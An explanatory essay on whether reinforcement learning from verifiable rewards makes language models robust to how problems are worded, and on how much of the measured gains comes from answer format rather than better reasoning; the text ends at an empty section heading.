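# Does reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards make models robust to how a problem is presented?

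## The question, and what would answer it

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, usually in mathematics, sometimes in programming or logic. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training models after pretraining, the initial training on text. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and no reward for any other answer. The gains can be large. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training of this kind raised the DeepSeek-R1-Zero model's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

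A benchmark score like that usually rests on one wording of each problem. The same problem could be written in other words, in symbols, or in another language without changing its answer. Does the skill that RLVR adds carry over to those other forms, or does training mostly strengthen responses tied to the forms it used? *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether current RLVR can produce reasoning that does not depend on the prompt. The paper studies models that read images as well as text.

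Language models were sensitive to how a problem is presented before RLVR. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier work, including a comparison of 20 models on 39 tasks, over 6.5 million test instances in all, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' scores and even their ranking. In another experiment, Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model from Meta, scored 45.48 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst. The question is therefore how RLVR affects an existing weakness, and answering it requires knowing what the training rewards.

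### How the training works

Training starts from a prompt, which contains a problem and usually some instructions. The model randomly samples several different complete responses, called *rollouts*. A program called the *verifier* finds the final answer in each rollout, compares it with a reference answer and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rollouts with reward 1 more probable and the others less probable.

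How much more probable depends on the algorithm. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If rollout *i* received the reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Take eight rollouts of which two are correct. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one; their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that is σ = 0.433. A correct rollout therefore has the advantage 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. GRPO applies this one number to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout. Two further terms in the objective keep the model from moving too far in one step or too far from a reference model, and neither depends on whether the answer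 was right.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with rewards of 0 and 1, the update for a prompt equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct rollouts and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The update is strongest when the group is evenly split, and there is no update when the rollouts are all right or all wrong, because σ is then 0. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they estimated that 44% of groups of eight give no update.

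Each GRPO group belongs to a single prompt, and so to a single way of stating the problem. Suppose a model solves an equation in all eight rollouts, but solves the same problem told as a story in none of eight. The model is very sensitive to presentation, but the verifier's rewards produce no update from either group because all the rewards within each group are the same. Ordinary GRPO never compares one presentation with another, so any robustness it produces is a by-product of raising the success rate on each prompt separately.

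Such a by-product is possible because all prompts share the same parameters, so an update from one prompt changes the model's behaviour on all the others, for better or worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports an experiment on how wrong answers spread when some prompts' verifiers accept them. With shared parameters, prompts whose verifier accepted the wrong answer made it more likely on every prompt, and prompts whose verifier rejected it made it less likely. Prompts stopped influencing one another once each had its own copy of the model. Training may well spread a good solution method across prompts in the same way, but it may also spread a habit.

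### Presentation and answer format

The word "format" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them has caused a good deal of trouble. The *presentation* of a problem is its wording, the order of its parts, its notation, its language, and the template around it. The *answer format* is where and how the model writes its result. Here is one small problem in four presentations.

| Presentation | Text |
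|---|---|
| Word problem | Maria buys three identical notebooks and a pen. The pen costs 2 euros and the bill comes to 14 euros. How many euros does one notebook cost? |
| Equation | Solve for x: 3x + 2 = 14. |
| Paraphrase | A bill of 14 euros covers one pen at 2 euros and three notebooks, all at the same price. What is the price of a notebook in euros? |
| Translation | Maria kauft drei gleiche Hefte und einen Stift. Der Stift kostet 2 Euro, die Rechnung beträgt 14 Euro. Wie viel Euro kostet ein Heft? |

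The answer is 4 each time, but some of the changes affect more than presentation. Setting up the equation is part of solving the problem, so a model that does better when given the equation may simply have less to do. The paraphrase leaves the work unchanged, so it is the cleaner test of sensitivity to form. The translation also leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it requires the model to understand German.

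The answer format varies independently of all this. A model may finish with `\boxed{4}`, the LaTeX command for a framed result, with "Answer: 4", or with a sentence that mentions four euros, and a verifier may score these very differently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a short verifier whose answer extractor takes the contents of the last box or, if there is no box, whatever follows "answer:". The verifier gives a reward only if this string is identical to the reference. If the reference is "4", it rewards `\boxed{4}` but not `\boxed{4 euros}`. It also gives no reward for "so each notebook costs 4", because the extractor finds no box or label.

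Tang and colleagues write the distinction into their notation. A prompt consists of an image, a question and an instruction about the form of the answer, and the reward is a product, V = V_f · V_c, where V_f is 1 if the response obeys the required format and V_c is 1 if it encodes the correct answer. Three of the four combinations give zero. A model that solved the problem and forgot the box receives the same reward as one that boxed nonsense. (Real verifiers also make plain mistakes in both directions, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model as noise in the reward.)

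In practice the two kinds of form occur together. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with one fixed template around every question, which included instructions to put the reasoning and the answer between separate tags. A format reward for the reasoning tags had the same weight as the accuracy reward. If a tester replaces that template with a bare question and the score drops, the model may have failed to solve the problem, or it may have solved it but written the answer in a place the answer extractor does not search. Only a test that keeps the answer format fixed, or accepts answers in other formats, can distinguish these two explanations.

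### Three things training might have done

If RLVR on problems presented one way raises a model's score on problems presented that way, what score should we expect when the same problems are presented in a way that training didn't include?

The hopeful hypothesis, robustness, is that training has improved the model's understanding of the problem itself, so the wording matters less than it did. If so, there should be fewer problems that the model solves in one form and misses in another, including forms it never trained on.

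The trigger hypothesis is that training strengthens a way of responding that appears only when the prompt has a certain feature, perhaps the training template or the terse style of competition problems. If so, scores should rise on the trained form but stay about the same on new presentations, and disagreement between the two should grow.

A third possibility is parallel gain, where accuracy rises by roughly the same amount in every presentation and the gap between presentations stays. The model gets better at mathematics but remains as sensitive to wording as before. Finding that gains "generalise" to reworded problems is evidence against triggers, but it does not distinguish robustness from parallel gain, since we would expect it under both. A real training run may also mix the three, with triggers governing the response to one kind of change in presentation and robustness the response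 to another.

Whether RLVR makes models robust to presentation is a separate question from the better-known one of whether it teaches them anything new. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps on the better-known question. Sceptics think RLVR makes a model better at selecting among solutions it could already produce, while optimists think it broadens what the model can do. Neither view, if correct, would settle whether presentation matters. A model that only learned to pick its good solutions more often might do so under every wording, and a model that learned a new method might apply it only when the prompt looks familiar. The paper also reports that changes in template and dataset version shift benchmark accuracy by several points, which is enough to obscure a modest gain and makes both questions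 harder to answer.

Tang and colleagues prove that the training curve cannot show whether a model is robust to how a problem is presented. Two models can behave identically on every training prompt and differ only on a format that training left out. Both earn the same training reward, and both may be optimal by that standard. At test time, their average rewards differ by the share of test prompts in the omitted format times the range of the reward. If 30% of the test prompts use that format and rewards run from 0 to 1, the difference is 0.3. In their construction, the worse model keeps writing answers in the training format when the instruction asks for a new one, so the failure is strictly one of answer format. But the same reasoning applies to unfamiliar wording, since the training reward doesn't measure performance on prompts left out of training. Which of the two models training will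 produce is an empirical question that the proof doesn't settle. *Training Prompt Matters* gives some reason for worry. When researchers fine-tuned models on paraphrased versions of the same training prompts, results on the trained task were often comparable, but the effects on other tasks differed drastically.

### Why accuracy is not enough

An experiment therefore has to test the same problems in at least two presentations. It also has to keep the results in pairs. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who used puzzles about the order of people in a line, sort each pair of answers into one of three classes. R is the share of problems that the model answers correctly in both presentations, D the share it answers wrongly in both, and U the share where exactly one answer is correct. The three add up to 1. From them follow

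mean accuracy = R + U/2
invariance = R + D

and R itself is *robust correctness*.

Two models can have the same average score on each presentation but differ in invariance, and testing them on more problems would not make the averages reveal the difference. Suppose each model attempts 100 problems in both presentations. Model A solves 80 in both and fails 20 in both, so R = 80, D = 20 and U = 0. Model B solves 60 in both, 20 only in one presentation and 20 only in the other, so R = 60, D = 0 and U = 40. Both models score 80% on each presentation, but Model A's invariance is 100% and Model B's is 60%.

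These are the extreme cases. Jiang and Zhai show that if the two accuracies are A₀ and A₁, robust correctness can lie anywhere from A₀ + A₁ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of A₀ and A₁. If both accuracies are 80%, it can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The problem also arises in practice. On their puzzles, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 70.0% in the original presentation and 72.0% in an equivalent one, a difference that was not statistically significant, but it got exactly one of the two right on 32.9% of the pairs.

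The measures also make the hypotheses easier to tell apart. The invented figures below cover 100 problems in a trained and a new presentation, before training and after three separate training runs. All three runs raise the score on the trained presentation from 50 to 75.

| | Correct, trained form | Correct, new form | R | D | U | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 70% |
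| Robustness | 75 | 73 | 70 | 22 | 8 | 92% |
| Triggers | 75 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 45 | 55% |
| Parallel gain | 75 | 65 | 55 | 15 | 30 | 70% |

Robust correctness rises in all three runs, even under triggers, so a rise in R does not by itself show that a model has become more robust. Invariance rises in one run, falls in another and stays the same in the third. But invariance also has a weakness, since it counts shared failure as agreement. A model that answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly invariant, yet it is right only half the time if half the correct answers are "no". For such questions, Jiang and Zhai correct for chance. If a model answers "yes" with frequency q, two unrelated answers would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The corrected figure is the model's agreement above that level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above it. Lucky agreement is rare on competition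 problems with numerical answers, but there two *different* wrong answers also count towards D, even though the model has not been consistent.

Comparing a model's disagreement before and after training can also mislead, because disagreement shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Each disagreement requires a failure in one of the two presentations, so U can never exceed twice the error rate. Suppose a model's successes in the two presentations are statistically independent, so that solving one tells us nothing about the other. At 50% accuracy it would disagree with itself on half the problems, and at 90% on only 18%. This drop would look like a gain in robustness, even though higher accuracy alone produced it.

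With more than two presentations, the same arithmetic has the opposite effect. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models about 103 theorems in up to eight equivalent wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was right 86% of the time but right under every wording for only 50% of the theorems. Six independent answers at 86% accuracy would all be correct only about 40% of the time. Thomas and Thomas therefore attribute most of the spread between models on this measure to compounding, and propose a fairer comparison that uses only theorems the models answer correctly in the standard wording. Of the 43 theorems that all the models solved in that wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 41.9% wrong in an equivalent wording, while DeepSeek V3 got 4.7% wrong. Differences in difficulty cannot explain that gap, and a before-and-after study of RLVR would benefit from using the same method.

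A careful experimenter also repeats identical prompts, because models usually answer by sampling and can give different answers to the same prompt. The repeats show how much disagreement arises without any change of wording. Rewritten problems must also keep their original meaning. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 machine-made paraphrases in one category of their own dataset and found that seven had changed the meaning. In MathCheck, a published benchmark, they found four faulty paraphrases among 129 groups of problems. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

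### A stronger demand: state robustness

Everything so far concerns the model's answers. A stronger requirement is that equivalent presentations bring the model into the same internal problem-solving state, so that it works on the notebook problem in the same way whether it read the story or the equation. We will call this *state robustness*, though the term is not standard. Papers on the subject use the terms "invariance" and "consistency", mostly to describe the model's outputs. By "state" we mean the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads and writes. The word usually means something else in reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as is usual for language models, the state is the sequence of tokens so far, so two wordings of a problem are different states by definition.

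The nearest existing distinction is probably between two ways that Irpan, Turner and colleagues train models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as a user's stated bias. One method trains the model's outputs, so that it gives the response it would have given without the cue, and the other trains its activations. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) offers some theoretical support for looking inside the model. It identifies a systematic shift in the outputs of the network's modules, caused by rewording that preserves meaning, as a crucial factor in whether a model is robust.

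The definition requires only the activations that represent the mathematics to match: that there are three equal unknowns, that 2 is subtracted from 14, and that a division follows. Other activations can differ, since a model that reads German must represent German words somewhere, and that shouldn't count as a failure. For a real network and a hard problem, it is difficult to say exactly which activations represent the mathematics, and the definition is only as precise as our ability to identify them.

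Matching answers do not guarantee matching states. A model could solve 3x + 2 = 14 by algebra and the story by trying prices until one fits, and it would be right both times. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it gives the model no reason to use the same method for both. Even the written reasoning is uncertain evidence of which method the model used. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) argue, in the words of their title, that *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Tang and colleagues explicitly require only that answers be invariant, which is sensible for anyone who wants a reliable product.

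A model can also be state-robust and wrong. If it misreads every version of the notebook problem in the same way, taking 14 euros to be the price of the notebooks alone, it is in the same state each time but always answers incorrectly. This case would add to D in the counts above. Once repeated prompts have ruled out sampling noise, flipped answers are evidence against state robustness, because something inside the model must have differed. Stable answers don't settle whether a model is state-robust, and investigating further requires measuring the activations or intervening on them.

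## How much of the measured gain is answer format

A benchmark score can rise after RLVR because the model solves more problems, or only because it now writes its answers where the answer extractor looks for them. Researchers have tried to separate these effects in two ways. Some train with a reward that ignores whether the answer is right and measure how much the score still rises. Others rescore a trained model's existing outputs with a different extractor.

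### Rewards that ignore the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. They used the same training problems in each run and changed only the rule for which rollouts receive a reward of 1. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

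| Reward | A rollout receives 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | its answer matches a wrong answer that the untrained model commonly gives | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a `\boxed{}` with something inside | 13.8 |

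These figures come from the June 2025 version. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still report the gains for true and random rewards but omit those for format and wrong-label rewards.

Since 13.8 is 47% of 29.1, it is tempting to conclude that answer format makes up almost half of what RLVR teaches this model. The model's outputs are evidence against that conclusion. Before training, 65% of its responses on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model had no means of running the code, so it wrote the program and then wrote what it expected the program to print. Shao and colleagues call this habit *code reasoning*. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and responses without it 28.0%. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

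The format reward made code reasoning more common, even though it checks only for a boxed answer. This is probably because GRPO credits every token of a rewarded rollout, so if rollouts with code reach a boxed answer more often, rewarding the box also rewards the code. After 150 steps, the model had switched from ordinary language to code on 152 of the 500 problems. It had solved 36 of those 152 before training and now solved 119. Its total correct answers on the benchmark rose from 247 to 357, so the problems where it switched to code accounted for 83 of the 110 extra correct answers. By step 300, the gain under this reward had shrunk from 22.0 points to 13.8.

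Two interventions support this account. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only rollouts that had a boxed answer and no Python, the format reward stopped improving the model. When they forced the untrained model to begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, a slightly larger gain than the format reward produced in 300 training steps. So a format reward can change how a model works on a problem as well as where it writes the answer, and we can't use the score of a format-reward run to measure how much of a gain comes from answer format.

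The wrong-label reward may partly be a format reward. A rollout can match a wrong label only if the verifier finds an answer in it, so the reward still favours responses that finish and state a result. Shao and colleagues also suggest that many wrong labels are close to the true answer, in which case the reward reinforces mostly sound reasoning.

### How a coin toss can raise a score

Gains from random rewards need another explanation, because the rewards don't depend on the rollout. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so when a coin toss sets the reward, correct and incorrect rollouts both have an average advantage of zero. Over many steps, the increases and decreases in a rollout's probability should cancel.

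Shao and colleagues argue that they don't cancel because of *clipping*, the term in GRPO that limits the size of each step. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. For each token it computes the ratio r between the token's present probability and its probability when the model sampled it. The objective then uses

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where A is the advantage, ε is a small number such as 0.2, and "clip" replaces r by the nearest limit if it lies outside the range. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once r exceeds 1 + ε. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once r falls below 1 − ε.

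If the clipping parameter ε is 0.2 and the model wrote a token with probability 0.9, clipping stops updates at 0.72 and 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping only limits decreases for this token. For a rare token with probability 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping restricts both increases and decreases. On average, updates from random rewards therefore slightly raise the probability of whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B that includes code, which rose to 95.6% of responses under random rewards, and the model's responses with code are more often correct.

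To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, two of which allow only one update per batch so that r stays at 1. Over 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code and accuracy, though runs with different random seeds drifted, some up and some down. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that clipping under spurious rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this is not enough to improve the score, so the habit that gets amplified must also be a useful one.

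Qwen models may also have seen the test problems during pretraining, in which case almost any training would bring out the memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random rewards, with inverted rewards given only for wrong answers, and with wrong majority labels. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model can have memorised, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. Shao and colleagues also found a clear advantage for true rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

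### Format and length as substitutes for the answer

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a correctness reward with a format reward, which checks that the final answer is a well-formed mathematical expression. The two training curves almost coincided for about the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the correctness run kept improving, but the format run barely did.

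Xin and colleagues then added a reward for length. If x is the length of a response as a fraction of the maximum, the length reward is

1 − (1 − x/p)² for x up to p, and 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² beyond it,

with p normally set to 0.5. A response half the maximum length earns 1, one at a quarter of the maximum earns 0.75, and one that fills all the available space earns −1. A badly formatted response can never earn a positive total. The table gives average scores over MATH-500 and two competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The last column is computed from the others.

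| Base model | Before | Correctness reward | Format reward | Format and length | Format gain as share of correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra training (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% |
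| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

Xin and colleagues say that training on format and length together reaches over 90% of the performance of correctness training on every model. This compares final scores, which include whatever the model could do before training. As a share of the gain from correctness training, the figure is 78% for the 72B model, 85% for Llama and 88% for Mathstral. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on format and length beats correctness training by 3.8 points, but 2.2 of those points come from two of the 30 AIME problems.

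These gains do not depend on clipping, since rewards for format and length still brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 55.0 with clipping switched off. Unlike a random reward, a format reward distinguishes between rollouts by their format, so it can steer the model without a bias in the algorithm.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much of a gain on mathematics comes from readable answers. On MATH-500, with answers sampled at random, they measured how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B used the right format and how often its answer was correct:

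| | Right format | Correct answer | Correct among those in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format reward | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Correctness reward | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

We calculated the last column ourselves by division, assuming that a badly formatted answer always counts as wrong. The column hardly changes under the format reward, so most of that gain came from answers becoming readable. Under the correctness reward, the share of responses in the right format rose by 7.7 points. If these additional responses were right as often as the model's other well-formatted answers had been, they would account for about 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained. On these assumptions, a little under half of the gain from ordinary RLVR came from format, and the rest came from better answers. This is consistent with the finding about code, since a response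 that switches to code may also be more likely to end in a readable answer.

### Why some models respond and others don't

Shao and colleagues tested the same rewards on eight more models. Qwen2.5 models without the mathematical specialisation improved under every reward except, in some cases, the random one. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse unless the reward was informative. The difference again matches how each model behaved before training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never wrote code on MATH-500, and forcing it to start with Python cut its score from 36.8% to 15.2%. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its responses and did worse with code than without it. Format and wrong-label rewards harmed this model, but when they also required responses without code, it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively.

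In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose more generally that spurious rewards work when the base model already fits the task. They call this fit *model-task alignment* and measure it by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a high pass@k but a lower score on single attempts can reach the correct answer but often doesn't on a given attempt. Xin and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 94.0% of MATH-500 at least once in 64 attempts before any training, and 94.4% after correctness training.

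To distinguish fit from memorisation, Wu and colleagues cut test questions off partway and asked the models to complete them. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word 21.2% of the time. It never did so on the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to need little prior knowledge, although its pass@k there was high. SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, was unfamiliar to both models they tested.

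| Model and task | Before | True | Random | Wrong label | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
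| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Llama's results on Operation matter most here because they show that spurious rewards can help a model outside the Qwen family on a task with no sign of leakage. Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation. The rule has exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-7B's 8.7-point gain on SynLogic from random rewards. We also can't tell from pass@k why a model fails to deliver an answer it can reach. It may choose a poor method, or it may give a correct answer that the extractor misses.

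True rewards beat all the alternatives in every row. On SynLogic, almost all of the improvement required them. The model went from 1.5% to 42.6% there, while a format reward added nothing, so it learned more than where to put its answer. The rewards that ignore the answer therefore don't provide a general figure for how much of RLVR's gains is format. They show that the share can be large for a model that has already learned the material, and that it can't be determined from a score alone.

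### Reading the same outputs twice

Re-scoring measures the format share more directly, because it doesn't involve another training run. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) re-scored models from the SimpleRL releases, which other researchers had trained with RLVR directly from public base models. The re-scoring gave boxed and unboxed answers equal credit, to test how much of the models' improvement outside mathematics would remain.

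First, the base model and the trained model each answer the same questions, and Lyu stores the outputs. An extractor copied from public evaluation or training code then scores both sets. The trained model's score minus the base model's is the *reported gain*. Next, an extractor of Lyu's own scores the same outputs. This *fixed extractor* accepts a letter inside `\boxed{}`, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", on a line by itself, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, the response counts as wrong, whichever model wrote it. The difference between the two models under this extractor is the *fixed-extractor gain*. Finally,

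format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain
format share = format gain / reported gain.

A question from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, shows why the extractors disagree. The question is about the average speed of a girl who ran 100 metres. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model ends with the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gives the base model no credit. On 500 such questions, training raised accuracy by 30.6 points when measured with the box-only extractor, but by 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, or 68% of the box-only gain.

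The remaining 9.8-point gain is probably still an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, a more lenient extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math repository found the correct letter, often because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. With that extractor, the gain on the same outputs is only 1.0 point. On a sample of 80 questions, language models used as judges rated each model correct 90.0% of the time. Training may therefore have improved the answers on this benchmark very little, or not at all.

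Lyu repeated the calculation on ARC-Challenge and two broader multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with four pairs of base and trained models. To avoid dividing by a gain that could be noise, Lyu pooled only the 46 comparisons in which the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read both models' answers about equally well. The reported gain averaged 22.5 points and the fixed-extractor gain averaged 4.0, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain (95% interval: 77% to 87%).

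Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the responses and recorded the letter each response gave as its final answer, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. They weren't shown which model had written a response or what the right answer was. Their readings put the share at 77%. The sample is too small to show whether that differs from 82%, and no person has checked the readings, but the check makes the result hard to attribute to one extractor's rules.

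The cause is that the trained models box their answers more often than the base models do. Among responses outside mathematics with an answer the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' responses contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. On questions where neither model ran out of space, the figures were 34.7% and 81.9%. Asking for a box in the prompt narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and lowers the share of the gain due to format from 86% to 79%.

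On mathematics, by contrast, moving answers into a box contributed almost nothing to the measured gain. Lyu also tested the models on MATH-500 and GSM8K (a set of school-level word problems), where answers are numbers or expressions instead of letters. Both the base and trained models boxed their answers in 96% to 97% of readable responses. In the comparisons with a clear gain, the average was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor, so these models did get better at stating correct answers to mathematics problems.

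That seems to clash with the estimate from Xin and colleagues' data, in which almost half of a gain on MATH-500 was format, because the two calculations define format differently. Lyu counts a gain as format only when the answer moves from a place the benchmark's extractor misses to one it finds. If the base model gives no readable answer and the trained model does, Lyu counts the improvement as real, whereas it counts as format in the estimate from Xin and colleagues' data. A model that has learned to finish its answers is certainly more useful, but whether it is better at mathematics is partly a matter of definition.

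### How far the re-scoring reaches

The 82% figure comes from only four pairs of models, all with about 7 billion parameters and all from the SimpleRL releases. Three of the pairs are built on Qwen models and account for 98.5% of the reported gain. The figure also covers only multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Other kinds of benchmark had too few usable comparisons to tell whether the format gain comes from the unfamiliar subject or from the multiple-choice form.

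A more serious limitation is that Lyu chose which extractors to use on which benchmarks. Extractors that search for a box first account for 97.6% of the reported gain, but the repositories they come from don't use them on these benchmarks. With the more lenient Qwen2.5-Math extractor, the share is 56% on the comparisons that use it. So the 82% is not an estimate of how much the SimpleRL developers overstated their results, and Lyu doesn't present it as one.

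Still, the measured gain depends heavily on whether the base model's answers are read correctly. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. On Lyu's outputs, with a prompt that asks for the box, the fixed extractor gives 53.6% before training and 57.4% after, while the box-only extractor gives 24.0% and 55.8%. The three scores for the trained model are within two points of each other, but those for the base model differ by almost 30, so the measured gain ranges from 3.8 to 31.8 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu had made a similar complaint in a 2025 essay on seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most of the seven reported base-model scores below the official ones, and they named answer format and parsing among the causes.

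The result also did not hold for a larger pair of models. Lyu re-scored Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, having declared beforehand that a format share below 40% would mean the finding applied only to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed its answer 99.2% of the time when asked, and the trained model did so only 14.8% of the time when not asked, so training had created little of the difference in boxing that a format gain depends on. This pair differs from the others in size, training method and who trained it, and we can't tell from one pair which of these matters.

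A change in answer format can also lower a model's score and hide its ability. In a small pilot with Llama 3.1 8B, training moved answers out of the places the fixed extractor reads, and the trained model scored 19 points lower than its base model. When the extractor could read an answer, the trained model was right 75.5% of the time and the base model 73.8%.

### What this means for claims about transfer

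Gains outside mathematics matter because researchers read them as a sign that RLVR teaches something general. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves performance in other domains, and that it does so better than supervised learning, in which a model imitates written solutions.

Lyu's re-scoring suggests that when an evaluation extracts the answer letter from generated text, some of the apparent transfer may be answers the base model already gave. Developers used this method for at least 13 of the 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside mathematics that Lyu found in 18 recent releases. However, Lyu did not re-score Huan and colleagues' outputs, so the size of any format gain in their results is unknown.

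The re-scoring does not test the comparison with supervised tuning, because all of Lyu's trained models went straight from a base model to reinforcement learning. Extraction errors would distort that comparison only if the two kinds of training led to different answer habits, and there is a little evidence that they can. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used the right format in 88.7% of its responses after supervised tuning on a fixed set of solutions, against 95.0% after reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. An extractor that required the format would favour the model trained with reinforcement learning. But the supervised model was also right less often, 51.3% against 74.0%, and that gap is much too wide for a 6.3-point difference in format to explain. Supervised tuning on the model's own well-formatted responses, sampled afresh during training, reached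 95.0% on format and 71.3% on answers. Answer habits may therefore depend more on whether a model trains on its own outputs than on whether the method is reinforcement learning.

Xin and colleagues also found that training on mathematics can raise scores in other subjects even without a reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on four programming and science benchmarks. The average score rose from 36.2 to 37.8 when they rewarded correctness, and to 42.7 when they rewarded only format. Some general change in how the model responds must have produced that difference, but without a second check of the outputs we can't tell how much of it came from the answers themselves.

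### Output habits and reworded problems

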